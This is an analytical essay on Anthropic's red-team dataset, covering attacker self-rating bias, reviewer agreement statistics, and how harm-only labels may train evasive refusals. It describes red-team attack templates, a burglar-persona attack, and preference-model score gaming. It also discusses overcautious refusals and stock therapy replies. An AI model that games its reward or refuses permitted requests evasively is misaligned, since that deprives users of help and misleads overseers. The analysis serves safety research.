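As far as the published terms show, attackers were paid by the set or by the hour, and earned the same for an attack they rated 0 as for one they rated 4. Bai and colleagues even chose their select group largely for how well people wrote. Attackers also didn't know which version they were talking to, so they couldn't deliberately favor the one Anthropic hoped would do well. They might have guessed from its behavior, especially with rejection sampling, which tended to avoid harm by being evasive.

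Pride is harder to rule out. Ganguli and colleagues report that attackers enjoyed the work and felt motivated by a mission to make AI less harmful. For someone with that motive, finding a failure is a contribution, so a rating of 4 may feel more useful than a 0. But anyone who took the mission seriously also had a reason to rate honestly.

Attackers were paid by the set, so they could earn more per hour by working faster. Some reused a template, "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y," and changed only the group and the letter. Ganguli and colleagues considered this data low-quality and attributed it to workers trying to complete more tasks in less time.

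Template attacks take little work, so effort justification should hardly affect how attackers rate them. But a worker in a hurry may rate carelessly, for instance by clicking the same end of the scale each time, which could contribute to the two peaks in the ratings. A small group wrote most of the attacks, so a few of its members could have raised the overall success rate by reusing a template that reliably worked, without discovering anything new about the assistant.

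### Why the two measures disagree about larger models

On average, the preference model's lowest harmlessness score for an attack fell as the attacker's rating rose, as it should if both reflect harm. But the scores varied widely among attacks with the same rating. Even the worst reply to an attack rated 4 could score as fairly harmless, and a reply to an attack rated 0 could score as quite harmful.

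Some of this variation has causes other than attacker bias. The score depends on the worst reply, while the rating covers the whole conversation and probably also reflects how far the attacker got with the plan. An attacker who wants burglary advice and gets an unprompted insult instead may give a 0, even though the insult lowers the score. Longer conversations also give the assistant more chances to produce a very low score. However, Ganguli and colleagues found that using each conversation's average score instead of its lowest did not significantly change their results.

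By both measures, rejection sampling made the assistant harder to attack, while the fourteen-conversation prompt made little difference. With RLHF, only the harmlessness scores improved as the model got larger.

Random noise alone is unlikely to have hidden a sizable trend in the success ratings. Attackers made at least 2,292 attempts on each size of RLHF model. If those attempts were independent, the standard error of each average rating would be at most about 0.04 points. The true uncertainty is larger because the same people made many of the attempts, but it would have to be much larger to hide a drop of half a point.

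Larger RLHF models may have been safer even though the success ratings didn't reflect it. Attackers would have had to work harder for smaller concessions, and that effort, or a lower standard, would have led them to rate those concessions generously. Alternatively, the ratings may have been right, and larger RLHF models were better at scoring well with the preference model without being safer in any way a person would notice. Both explanations predict rising harmlessness scores and flat success ratings.

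Neither the attackers' ratings nor the harmlessness scores can show whether effort or pride distorted the ratings. The ratings can't be used to check themselves, and the scores come from a preference model that isn't independent of the attackers. If attackers consistently mistook crude language for serious harm, for example, the model would learn the same mistake.

When an attacker compares two replies for harm, the same work has gone into both, so effort should not favor either. A tendency to overrate hard-won attacks could therefore distort the success ratings without much affecting the preference model's harmlessness score. That would make the score a useful check for the plain and prompted versions, which were not trained or selected using it.

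The preference model scores are a poor check on the attackers' ratings for the RLHF models, and possibly poorest for the largest. Each RLHF model was trained against a preference model of its own size, and Ganguli and colleagues don't state which size produced the published scores. If it was the 52-billion-parameter one, then only the largest RLHF model was scored by the preference model it was trained against, and that alone could have raised its scores.

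### What the adjustment for each attacker removes

Ganguli and colleagues adjusted for the plans with a statistical model that also gave each attacker a separate baseline, which absorbs anything constant about a person. If an attacker's ratings are all a point too high or too low, their baseline shifts by roughly a point, and comparisons between versions are mostly unaffected.

But the baseline doesn't show whether an attacker with high average ratings was skilled or just rated generously. Some attackers could have been more skilled, since Ganguli and colleagues used the same method with the harmlessness score and found that some were much better than others at drawing out harmful replies. The adjustment works equally well in both cases when comparing versions of the assistant, so it doesn't estimate how much attackers overrated themselves.

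The statistical model also can't remove a bias that changes from one conversation to the next. Suppose an attacker adds half a point whenever a conversation goes beyond three turns. If attacks usually succeed after two turns on a plain model and after four on an RLHF model, the RLHF model's ratings will be half a point too high. The statistical model would attribute this to the assistant's type, since it happens with one type and not the other. A similar error would occur if an attacker's standard slipped over several months and they tested the safer versions later.

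Ganguli and colleagues also added the harmlessness score as a predictor in their model of the success rating, and the rating as a predictor in their model of the score. Their main results didn't change. This is a useful check on whether the findings depend on one choice of analysis, but it is subject to the harmlessness score's problems and doesn't measure effort.

### How could someone test for effort directly?

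No published study appears to have tested whether effort changes red-teamers' ratings of their own attacks. The closest is *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), in which 20 people made 82 attacks, averaging 6.7 turns each. Of these, 52 counted as successful, 14 as ambiguous and 16 as unsuccessful. Participants also completed a standard workload questionnaire, where effort had the highest average of the six scores. These figures describe effort and success separately, so they don't show whether the two are related. With 20 people, a correlation between them would have to be about 0.44 or higher to be statistically significant.

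Anthropic's released data would allow a larger test, because researchers can count the turns in each transcript and compare conversations by the same attacker. They would also need new, independent judgments of how harmful the replies were. They could then estimate:

rating = baseline for the attacker + b × number of turns + c × independently judged harm + effect of the assistant's version + remainder

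A positive b would mean that the same attacker rates longer conversations higher than shorter ones that reviewers consider equally harmful. The busiest attackers each wrote hundreds of conversations, so there are many by the same person to compare. Because the ratings cluster at 0 and 4, a method for ordered categories would fit them better than a straight line.

The judgments of harm would have to be accurate. Longer conversations tend to become more harmful, so if the reviewers missed some of that harm, b would partly reflect it, and this would look like an effect of effort. Having several reviewers per conversation would reduce this error. Automated judges would cost less, but Wan and colleagues found that the choice of judge and cutoff could change which of two models looked more resistant to attack. Researchers would at least want to repeat the analysis with different judges.

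The number of turns is also an imperfect measure of effort, since attackers decided when to stop. Someone who succeeds with the first message may stop and rate the attack a 4, which would push b down even if effort does inflate ratings. Others may keep going because the attack is working. Researchers could also count the words each attacker typed, or measure how much a message differs from that person's earlier ones, which would distinguish new ideas from reused templates.

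Researchers could avoid this problem with an experiment in which the assistant refuses one group of attackers once and another group five times before giving both the same mildly harmful reply. If the second group gave higher ratings, the cause could be the extra work or the contrast between the reply and so many refusals. To separate these causes, researchers could have other people rate the same conversations. These raters would see the contrast but would not have done the work, so if the extra refusals raised the attackers' ratings more than theirs, the difference would have to come from having carried out the attack.

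## How far did independent reviewers agree with the attackers?

After collecting the data, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic asked other people to rate a random sample of the attacks, 500 on the prompted model with 52 billion parameters and 500 on the RLHF model of the same size. Three reviewers read each transcript and rated how successful the attacker had been at making the assistant "say something bad." They used the attackers' 0-to-4 scale, with similar wording, and tagged each transcript with up to two of 20 topics.

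The reviewers agreed moderately with the attackers, and somewhat less than they agreed with one another. They checked only the success ratings and didn't choose between pairs of replies, so their reviews provide little evidence about the harm comparisons used to train the preference model.

### How Fleiss's kappa works

Two people who both call nearly every attack a failure will agree most of the time, even if neither reads the transcripts carefully. Researchers therefore usually correct for chance agreement, and the correction can be large. In *Just Say No* (2021), a study of offensive language in replies by people and chatbots, pairs of workers agreed on 82.8% of the labels, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was only 0.42.

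Ganguli and colleagues used Fleiss's kappa, which works with more than two raters:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o, the observed agreement, is the share of rater pairs who gave the same answer, averaged over all conversations. P_e is the agreement expected by chance. For yes-or-no ratings, *Bayesian Joint Modeling of Interrater and Intrarater Reliability with Multilevel Data* (2024) defines P_e as p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of all ratings that are "yes." Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

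Suppose four people each rate whether four attacks succeeded. The first attack gets four "yes" ratings, the second gets three, the third gets one, and the fourth gets none. Four people make six pairs. All six pairs agree on the first and last attacks, and three of the six agree on each of the other two, so P_o is 75%. Half of the 16 ratings are "yes," so P_e is 50%. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.5.

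### The results

Kappa among the attacker and the three reviewers was 0.32 on the full scale. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the ratings to yes or no, counting 3 and 4 as success. Agreement among the three reviewers alone was modestly higher on both scales, with a kappa of 0.55 on the yes-or-no version. The researchers don't give the reviewers' figure for the full scale.

The 0.32 overstates the disagreement because Fleiss's kappa treats a 0 and a 1 as disagreeing as much as a 0 and a 4. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes a weighted kappa for pairs of raters that counts near misses as partial agreement, and Krippendorff's alpha can do the same for larger groups. Agreement rose from 0.32 to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no, which suggests that many of the disagreements were about how well an attack had worked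 rather than whether it had worked. However, the yes-or-no version treats a 2 and a 3 as opposite answers.

Ganguli and colleagues describe the agreement as "poor to fair." Under a common convention, both 0.49 and 0.55 count as "moderate," but James points out that not all researchers accept its cutoffs. Attackers reported success in about 35% of all attacks. If the same share of ratings in the sample were "yes," two reviewers would agree about 55% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.55 would mean that they gave the same answer about 80% of the time.

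### How well did attackers and reviewers agree?

The published kappas don't separate the attacker's agreement with the reviewers from the reviewers' agreement with each other, but it's possible to estimate it. Of the six pairs among four raters, three consist of the attacker and a reviewer, and the other three consist of two reviewers. The observed agreement for the whole group is therefore the average of the agreement in those two sets of pairs. If chance agreement is the same in both, kappa averages in the same way:

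0.49 = ½ × (attacker–reviewer kappa) + ½ × 0.55

This gives an attacker–reviewer kappa of 2 × 0.49 − 0.55, or about 0.43. Ganguli and colleagues do not report this figure. It is inferred from published numbers that are rounded, so it could be anywhere from about 0.42 to 0.45.

At a 35% success rate, a kappa of 0.43 means an attacker and a reviewer agreed about 74% of the time, compared with 80% for two reviewers. Replacing one reviewer with the attacker would therefore add about five or six disagreements per 100 conversations.

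James recommends reporting confidence intervals with agreement figures, but Ganguli and colleagues don't give any. With 1,000 independent conversations, each kappa would have a standard error of roughly 0.02, so the gap between 0.43 and 0.55 would be unlikely to be due to chance. The real uncertainty is larger because a small number of people supplied most of the ratings.

### Did attackers rate their attacks higher or lower than reviewers did?

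Kappa measures how much people disagree, but not in which direction. If an attacker says "success" and a reviewer says "failure," kappa falls by as much as it would if they swapped answers. The review experiment therefore doesn't show whether effort or pride inflated the attackers' ratings, or whether disappointment lowered them.

The table shows three hypothetical cases that would each produce the published values of 0.49 and 0.55. In all three, attackers call 35% of the attacks successful.

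| Reviewers' success rate | Agreement between two reviewers | Agreement between attacker and reviewer | Attacker–reviewer kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 83% | 76% | 0.43 |
| 35% | 80% | 74% | 0.43 |
| 45% | 78% | 72% | 0.43 |

In the first case attackers overrate their success by ten percentage points relative to the reviewers, and in the last they underrate it by ten. The estimate stays close to 0.43 in both cases, so it holds up even when chance agreement isn't quite equal. But this also means that the kappas are compatible with a considerable bias in either direction.

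Comparing the two groups' average ratings would show whether reviewers tended to give higher or lower ratings than the attackers, but Ganguli and colleagues don't report the reviewers' average. Outsiders can't calculate it because the released data leaves out the reviewers' ratings. No published re-analysis appears to have answered the question another way. If Anthropic kept the ratings, it could answer the question by publishing both groups' averages for each model.

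An average could still look accurate when individual ratings were unreliable, for example if half of the attackers were generous and half were harsh. Publishing the difference between each attacker's ratings and the reviewers' would be more informative.

### Agreement on which reply was worse

There is less evidence on choices between replies. Bai and colleagues compared their own choices with their workers' on about 320 pairs of replies and found average agreement of about 63%, which they call poor compared with similar projects. They measured agreement only in retrospect.

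People choosing at random between two replies would agree half the time, so 63% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.26. This is lower than any kappa from the review experiment, but the tasks were different: reviewers of whole attacks see many clear refusals and clear failures, while people comparing two replies may have to choose between similar refusals.

The 63% agreement rate also covers both helpfulness and red-team comparisons, because the 320 pairs came from a test set that mixed the two. Red teaming made up about 31% of the data behind that test set, so a random sample of 320 would contain only about 100 red-team pairs. If researchers and workers agreed on 60% of the helpfulness pairs, they must have agreed on nearly 70% of the red-team pairs to average 63%. If they agreed on 70% of the helpfulness pairs, the red-team figure would be about 48%, slightly worse than guessing.

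Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unusually hard, because their preference model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set. Sampling error alone gives the 63% figure a margin of about five points either way.

The largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, even though it was trained on the workers' choices. One explanation is that many of the workers' disagreements with the researchers were individual errors, which partly cancel out in training. If the workers had shared a strong bias, the model should have learned it and disagreed with the researchers too. But the difference and the sample were both small, so this is only weak evidence for that explanation.

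### Why agreement was a poor test of quality

According to Bai and colleagues, researchers usually check labelers by carefully labeling a small set of examples themselves and giving those examples to every labeler, along with other tasks that several labelers share. Labelers who often disagree with the researchers or with one another need correction.

Measuring agreement works best when everyone labels the same fixed material. In Anthropic's task, each worker created their own conversation and so faced different choices, which undermined the peer reviews that Bai and colleagues tried. A conversation's quality depended on the topic, the worker's writing and the model. Frequent model updates also changed the choices, so a worker's agreement score could change even if their judgment didn't.

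The most awkward problem was that workers who took on difficult topics got low agreement scores. Suppose one attacker asks for slurs and gets one reply that contains them and one that refuses. Almost any reviewer will agree with the attacker about which reply is worse. Another attacker asks for subtly misleading medical advice and gets two plausible answers, only one of which is dangerous. Reviewers may miss the difference, so this attacker may get a lower score despite being the better judge.

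Screening attackers by how often reviewers agreed with them could therefore have rewarded the wrong people. The template attacks that asked for an insulting term starting with a given letter would probably have produced high agreement, since anyone can see whether the assistant supplied an insult. Attackers looking for less obvious harms would have had a reason to stop looking for them.

Judging workers by the quality of their reviews worked no better. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had achieved their results without sophisticated quality controls. That is true of the trained assistant's overall performance, but it does not establish how many individual labels were wrong.

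### Authorship or an unclear standard?

The yes-or-no kappa was 0.45 short of perfect agreement between two reviewers and about 0.57 short between an attacker and a reviewer. By this rough measure, about four-fifths of the disagreement between attackers and reviewers is what you would expect between any two reviewers, and the rest comes from whatever set attackers apart from reviewers.

Authorship is only one of those differences. The reviewers were all from Upwork, while most attackers came from Mechanical Turk. The reviewers also shared a Slack channel where they could ask questions and discuss interesting conversations. This may have helped them form a common idea of success, which would raise their agreement with each other and widen the gap with the attackers. For both reasons, authorship probably accounts for less than a fifth of the disagreement.

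Part of the authorship effect may be useful. An attacker who knew the plan could have spotted a dangerous answer that reviewers missed, and this would lower kappa just as much as an inflated rating would. Even if authorship accounts for only a small share of the disagreement, the bias it causes could still be large, because a tendency that most attackers share won't cancel out across 1,000 conversations, as the reviewers' errors largely may.

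The other four-fifths can't all be due to Anthropic leaving "harmful" undefined. Some of it must be haste or inattention, and some probably comes from questions a definition wouldn't settle. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) asked workers to label messages from adversarial conversations the workers had not taken part in. They gave the workers descriptions of four categories of offensive language, such as hate speech and personal attacks. Krippendorff's alpha was still only 0.41 for the type of offense and 0.53 for whether a message was offensive at all. The second figure is close to the 0.55 among Anthropic's reviewers, although Xu and colleagues' workers labeled single messages and had clearer categories.

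A clearer standard would probably still help. Wan and colleagues distinguish whether a model did what the attacker asked from whether its output could cause harm. An assistant that answers a request for bomb-making instructions with steps that would never work has complied without necessarily creating a danger. The instruction to judge whether the assistant said "something bad" doesn't specify which of these reviewers should count.

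In their own labeling, Wan and colleagues resolved this with a written rule. For weapons and hacking, any attempt at the steps counted as success, while fake news had to be capable of causing harm. Of the eight automated judges they tested, the one that best matched these labels (κ = 0.81) used a yes-or-no format and stated criteria. The judges' instructions differed in other ways too, so the criteria may not be the only reason for the closer match. One person supplied all the human labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much a written rule would improve agreement between people.

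In the same experiment, all eight automated judges gave the same verdict on 928 of 1,040 replies, but the other 112 included 39 of the 48 that the human annotator had labeled successful attacks. Ganguli and colleagues' kappas also average over easy and hard cases, so agreement may have been considerably worse on the conversations that mattered most. They don't report agreement separately for the prompted and RLHF models, which might have shown whether partial refusals were harder to judge than open cooperation.

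### The cost to reviewers

Attackers could avoid subjects they found too upsetting, but reviewers had to read conversations on subjects other people had chosen. Reviewing 1,000 conversations three times each took about 3,000 readings, and doing the same for every attack in the dataset would have taken nearly 117,000.

To reduce this risk, Ganguli and colleagues consulted people who had worked on the safety of content moderators at large technology companies, and used only Upwork workers with whom they had a closer relationship. They paid by the hour, at $20 or more, so that reviewers had no quota to meet. Reviewers could also preview a conversation and skip it. This was a sensible protection, but it may have affected the ratings slightly, because only people willing to read the most disturbing conversations rated them.

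The researchers also sent reviewers an optional survey, initially after every ten tasks, or 100 conversations. It asked how strongly the work had made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). They received 49 responses from a pool of 15 people. Average ratings for negative feelings were low, at 0.31 for upset, 0.24 each for ashamed, nervous and afraid, and 0.16 for hostile. Attentive had the highest average, at 1.73, followed by active at 1.33. Several reviewers wrote that they enjoyed the work.

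These results are encouraging, but they come from a small group that answered irregularly. Reviewers who found the work distressing may have been less likely to respond or to keep reviewing. An average can also hide a few bad experiences. An average of 0.31 across 49 responses could mean that reviewers reported being slightly upset in 15 of them, or very upset in three or four and not at all upset in the rest.

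## How could choosing the worse reply reward evasive refusals?

An attacker who judges harm correctly in every pair could still produce training data that rewards poor replies. When the attacker marks one reply as more harmful, the other becomes the preferred example, however poor it is. An evasive refusal such as "I can't answer that" is rarely the more harmful of two replies, so it should be preferred almost every time it appears beside a harmful one.

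Suppose an attacker posing as a burglar asks how to tell when a house is empty. The assistant could list the signs, or it could say "I can't answer that." It could also refuse and explain that it won't help anyone choose a house to rob, that a break-in can leave people afraid in their own home, and that it's willing to talk about whatever is behind the plan. Most people would probably call this last reply the best. But the attacker sees only two replies and judges only which is more harmful. If one of them is the list, the attacker picks it as the more harmful, and the other reply gets the same credit whether it is the evasive refusal or the explained one.

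The preferred reply can still be harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues found that many preferred replies in the released data were chosen only because the alternative was worse.

Asking attackers to mark the less harmful reply would not have solved this by itself. With only two replies, marking one as less harmful also marks the other as more harmful, so an attacker who judged harm the same way would produce the same label. If attackers had to choose the best reply overall, however, an explained refusal could beat an evasive one. Bai and colleagues planned to have workers choose the best possible response in future data. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues told the people comparing finished models to prefer the more thoughtful reply when two were similarly harmless.

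### How wins turn into rewards

Turning the preference model's formula around shows how large a lead in score a given win rate produces. The formula is known as the Bradley-Terry model, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as a common way to model choices between pairs of replies. If P is the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B, the difference between their scores is

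r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

If evasive refusals win 90% of their comparisons with harmful replies, they score ln(9), or about 2.2 points, higher. RLHF uses the score as the reward, so an assistant that often gives harmful replies can gain a lot by switching to evasive refusals.

If attackers choose evasive and explained refusals equally often, the gap is zero, and the assistant gains nothing by explaining itself. Training would then probably settle on whichever kind of refusal is easier to produce. Bai and colleagues point out that "I can't answer that" takes little sophistication, because the assistant only has to recognize that a request is harmful. To explain a refusal, it also has to work out what the harm is and write sensibly about it.

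Explaining a refusal also creates more chances to make a mistake. Suppose one explained refusal in ten gives the burglar a useful tip and scores 2.2 points lower. The average score for explained refusals then falls by 0.22 points, even if attackers have no preference between explained and evasive refusals when both are done well.

A small preference for evasive refusals would make the problem worse. If evasive refusals win 60% of comparisons with explained ones, they score ln(1.5), or about 0.4 points, higher.

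Such a gap can arise even if attackers never compare the two kinds of refusal directly. Suppose evasive refusals win 90% of comparisons with harmful replies and explained refusals win 80%, perhaps because attackers sometimes see a hint in the explanation. Evasive refusals then score 2.2 points above harmful replies, and explained refusals score only 1.4 points above. The formula predicts that an evasive refusal would beat an explained one about 69% of the time. A real preference model scores particular texts rather than types of reply, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

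RLHF often includes a safeguard against chasing small differences in score. Bai and colleagues subtracted a penalty when the assistant's replies moved away from those of the model they started with:

total reward = preference model score − λ × D_KL

D_KL measures how much the two models' replies differ and is zero if they are the same. The researchers set λ to 0.001, and D_KL typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points. In theory, training with this reward would eventually multiply the odds of one reply over another by exp(gap/λ). With a gap of 0.4 points, that is exp(400), which would all but eliminate explained refusals. Real training stops long before this point, but the penalty would do very little to slow the shift away from explained refusals. The researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

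They also saw no good reason to use the preference model's score directly as the reward, and suggested that penalizing bad behavior more strongly might improve the worst replies. A stronger penalty could also make evasion more attractive. If the penalty for a harmful slip were 4.4 points instead of 2.2, explained refusals that slipped one time in ten would lose 0.44 points on average.

### Conversations that continue from the worse reply

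The attacker continues from the worse reply, so when one reply refuses and the other lists burglary tips, the refusal is dropped from the conversation. Suppose each reply has a 30% chance of being harmful, whatever came before it. A conversation would then contain only harmless replies if both options were harmless at every turn, which would be true of 49% of conversations after one turn, 24% after two and 12% after three. If the attacker continued from the less harmful reply instead, the figures would be 91%, 83% and 75%. The real difference is probably larger, because an assistant that has just helped with a burglary is more likely to help again.

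Every assistant reply that remains in a red-team conversation, including any explained refusal, is therefore one the attacker judged more harmful than the alternative, sometimes only slightly. The data may show an explained refusal being judged less harmful, but the conversation then continues from the other reply, so the data can't show what a good assistant would say next if the burglar argued back.

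This matters because talking someone out of a burglary usually takes more than one message. Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that could explain why a request was harmful and perhaps persuade the person not to pursue it. They concluded that, beyond the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request might look like. "Never" may be slightly too strong, since an assistant that has started to comply can still produce a thoughtful refusal, and training would favor that refusal over a harmful reply, but such cases were probably uncommon.

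The researchers also reused these conversations as prompts for RLHF, so the later turns often trained the assistant to reply after it had already helped an attacker. A sudden "I can't answer that" is a safe reply at that point, but it isn't a good example for conversations where the assistant has behaved well from the start.

In the helpfulness task, workers kept the better reply, so those conversations tended to improve. Later rounds also gave the preference model many comparisons between good answers from better-trained assistants. The red-team data had few such comparisons. In the final round, Upwork workers could edit a reply, and the researchers stored the edited version as better than the original. That round included no red teaming, so attackers couldn't use this feature to write the refusals with explanations that the data lacked.

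Attackers can express a preference between two kinds of refusal only if both appear in the same pair. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those people express in it. If paired replies never differ in whether they include an explanation, the dataset can't measure a preference for explanation. Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest preferences, which may have left even fewer of these pairs. An attacker who thinks two refusals are about equally harmless has good reason to pick the weakest preference setting, which removes the comparison from the data.

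### What happened in the early models

Bai and colleagues report that many of their early RLHF models gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive. For example, the models recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Unlike "I can't answer that," this offers advice. But both are stock replies that are unlikely to look harmful in any sensitive conversation, and an assistant can use them without understanding much about the person's problem.

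To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers trained a 52-billion-parameter assistant and regularly tested it on prompts it had not seen in training. They scored its replies with the same preference model that supplied the reward. Scores on red-team prompts climbed to the upper end of the range in the comparison data, where there were few examples, while scores on helpfulness prompts stayed well within the range. The researchers concluded that they had trained too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness.

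High scores are also less reliable. The preference model was less accurate when both replies scored highly. In a separate experiment, the researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a preference model on each half. They used one model to train an assistant and the other to check the assistant's scores. The two models' scores agreed early on, but later the one used for training gave the assistant higher scores than the other did. An assistant can therefore keep raising its score after its replies have stopped improving.

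The assistant's repeated advice to seek therapy is more direct evidence of evasiveness than its high harmlessness scores, which a thoughtful refusal might also earn. The scores help explain why training didn't correct the evasiveness. The assistant was already close to the highest harmlessness scores the data could support, and nothing in the red-team data pushed it toward a better kind of refusal.

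Collecting more data of the same kind would not have helped much. If refusing is the least harmful thing an assistant can do, and attackers judge replies only by harm, then no reply can rate better than an evasive refusal. The researchers described refusing this way as easy to learn and hard to improve on.

This account also fits the finding that preference models trained only on red-team data did worse than chance on helpfulness comparisons. They favored the replies that workers had rejected as less helpful more often than not. So something that made replies preferred in the red-team data also made them unhelpful, and avoiding the request is an obvious candidate. But the result doesn't show that evasive refusals were preferred over explained ones, because a general preference for replies that give people less of what they asked for would have the same effect.

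The researchers partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in RLHF. They also suggested that their regular workers ask for help with tasks that only sound bad, such as rewriting an angry email full of curse words to make it friendly. By adjusting the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, they could produce assistants that avoided sensitive subjects almost entirely or ones that nearly always engaged, so the harm comparisons didn't make evasion inevitable. Still, more helpfulness prompts can teach an assistant when to help, but they don't necessarily teach it how to refuse well.

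### Choosing the best of 16 replies

Rejection sampling shows more directly what the preference model favored, because it only selects two of the prompted model's 16 replies and doesn't further train the model that wrote them. Ganguli and colleagues found the rejection sampling model the hardest to attack, but also inclined to be evasive.

Selecting replies by rank can make a rare kind of reply common. Suppose one in ten of the prompted model's replies to a harmful request is evasive, and the preference model ranks evasive replies above all others. Without selection, an attacker shown two replies would find both evasive 1% of the time. If the attacker saw the two top-ranked replies out of 16, both would be evasive about 49% of the time, or 86% if one reply in five were evasive. These cases matter most to the attacker because they leave no non-evasive reply to continue from.

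Ganguli and colleagues describe the evasiveness only as a qualitative impression and don't report how often it occurred. In one of their examples, the rejection sampling model answered a harmful question at first and became reluctant only as the conversation got worse.

The preference model also may not have favored evasion over explanation. If the prompted model hardly ever wrote a good refusal with an explanation, there would have been none among the 16 replies to choose. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by writing pairs of refusals, one evasive and one explained, and checking which the preference model scores higher. Anthropic didn't release its preference model, but others could train one on the released comparisons.

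### When the label is also the attacker's next move

Most of this mechanism doesn't depend on attackers judging their own conversations. A separate reviewer who marked the more harmful reply in each stored pair would also prefer an evasive refusal to a list of burglary tips. The reviewer would have the same trouble rewarding a refusal that explains itself over an evasive one, because neither is harmful.

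Under self-labeling, however, one click both labels the replies and chooses which one the attack continues from. Bai and colleagues describe workers as choosing a reply "with which to proceed." These two purposes usually agree when only one reply is harmful, because that reply is also more useful for continuing the attack. The purposes can conflict when both replies are refusals.

Suppose the burglar gets these two replies:

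- "I can't answer that."
- "I won't help anyone find an empty house to rob. If you're worried about your own home, I can suggest ways to protect it."

The second reply is no more harmful than the first, and it's more useful to an ordinary person. The attacker can also build on it by saying they are worried about their home and asking what a burglar would look for. But to continue from that reply, they have to mark it as more harmful, so the preference model learns from a comparison that favors the evasive refusal.

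Neither of Anthropic's two main papers on the red-team data reports attackers doing this, so it remains a hypothesis. It wouldn't have to happen often to matter. If attackers choose the explained refusal as an opening in 20% of such pairs and split the rest evenly, the evasive refusal wins 60% of the time (20% + 40%), which produces the 0.4-point gap from the earlier example. In general, if a share s of the choices are tactical, the evasive refusal wins 50% + s/2 of the time.

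When Bai and colleagues first asked workers to pick the least harmful reply, the workers sometimes made errors, which is some indirect evidence that an attacker's goal can interfere with labeling. Asking for the more harmful reply instead matched the label to the goal in most cases, but not when neither reply was harmful.

People also sometimes change their labels when they expect the labels to have consequences. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites work by Treiman and colleagues in which annotators who thought their answers would shape a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the norms they wanted. An attacker's choice has a more immediate consequence because it changes the conversation on the screen. But this evidence could also count against the hypothesis, because Anthropic told attackers that it would use their data in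 research to make other AI models less harmful. Someone who cared about that might label honestly even if it meant giving up a promising opening.

An attacker could honestly mark the explained refusal as worse, because "more harmful" could mean that a reply contains more harmful material or that it brings the attacker closer to getting some. Attackers had no definition of harm to settle which meaning was right. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often interpret the same question differently and form preferences on the spot. It reports that, in two RLHF datasets, leaving out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts.

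The effect might be small, or even reversed, for several reasons. Attackers who thought two refusals were equally harmless could choose the explained one at the weakest setting, continue the attack and have the comparison discarded. Some explained refusals may be more harmful, because they mention details an attacker could use. Some attackers may also prefer to continue from a short refusal, because once the assistant has said that burglary hurts people, it may be harder to get it to contradict itself.

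### What the released comparisons could show

*SEAL* (2024) classified the replies in the released helpfulness and red-team comparisons and found that 4.8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies were refusals. These equal rates don't settle whether the comparisons reward evasive refusals. Refusals could be preferred more often in the red-team data and rejected more often in the helpfulness data, so that the two patterns cancel out. The count also doesn't distinguish evasive refusals from explained ones.

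Movva and colleagues used a method that finds recurring differences between paired replies, had a language model describe them, and estimated how each difference affected a reply's chance of winning after adjusting for length. In the released comparisons, replies that went along with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing won 14 percentage points less often, as did replies that deflected or expressed uncertainty instead of answering directly.

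If attackers were marking down refusals that left an opening, replies with explanations or follow-up questions should win less often. Movva and colleagues estimated small effects in the opposite direction. Replies that avoided moral judgments or emotion won 5 points less often, and those that asked the user "why" won 4 points more often. But nine of the 24 differences they list had no statistically significant effect. The analysis also appears to combine helpfulness and red-team comparisons, so it can't show how attackers chose between two refusals.

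A better test would use only red-team pairs in which both replies refuse. Reviewers who didn't know which reply the attacker chose would judge whether either was more harmful, which one gave reasons for refusing, and which one left the attacker a way to continue the attack. If the hypothesis is right, attackers would mark the reply that left them a way to continue as worse in more than half of the pairs the reviewers judged equally harmless.

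The tendency should also be weaker near the end of a conversation, when the attacker has less use for an opening. Researchers could compare the fourth turn, where the instructions suggested stopping, with earlier turns. They shouldn't rely on whether the attacker sent another message, because a good opening could itself be the reason for continuing. They would need about 390 pairs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60%. Together, the two groups would make up less than 2% of the 42,000 red-team comparisons, though researchers would need more pairs if a few attackers supplied most of them.

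The released comparisons leave out attackers' weakest preferences, so this test would miss those cases. A new experiment could avoid the problem by having one group of attackers mark the more harmful reply first and then choose which reply to continue from. A second group would use Anthropic's original method, in which a single choice does both. If the second group marked refusals that gave reasons as more harmful more often than the first group did, the likely cause would be the need to steer the conversation.

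## Did the attackers' labels make the models evasive?

Anthropic trained assistants on the attackers' choices between replies, and the assistants became evasive. This could be because the attackers were judging replies to their own attacks, because Anthropic asked them only which reply was more harmful, or because the training pushed hard toward harmlessness. The remedy would be a new judge in the first case, a new instruction in the second, and a new reward in the third.

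The most direct test would be to train one assistant on attackers' choices and another on outsiders' choices between the same replies, but no published study appears to have done this. The available evidence comes from an audit of the data and from projects that changed the question labelers were asked or the reward. It suggests that the question was the main cause of the evasiveness.

### What kind of replies did attackers prefer?

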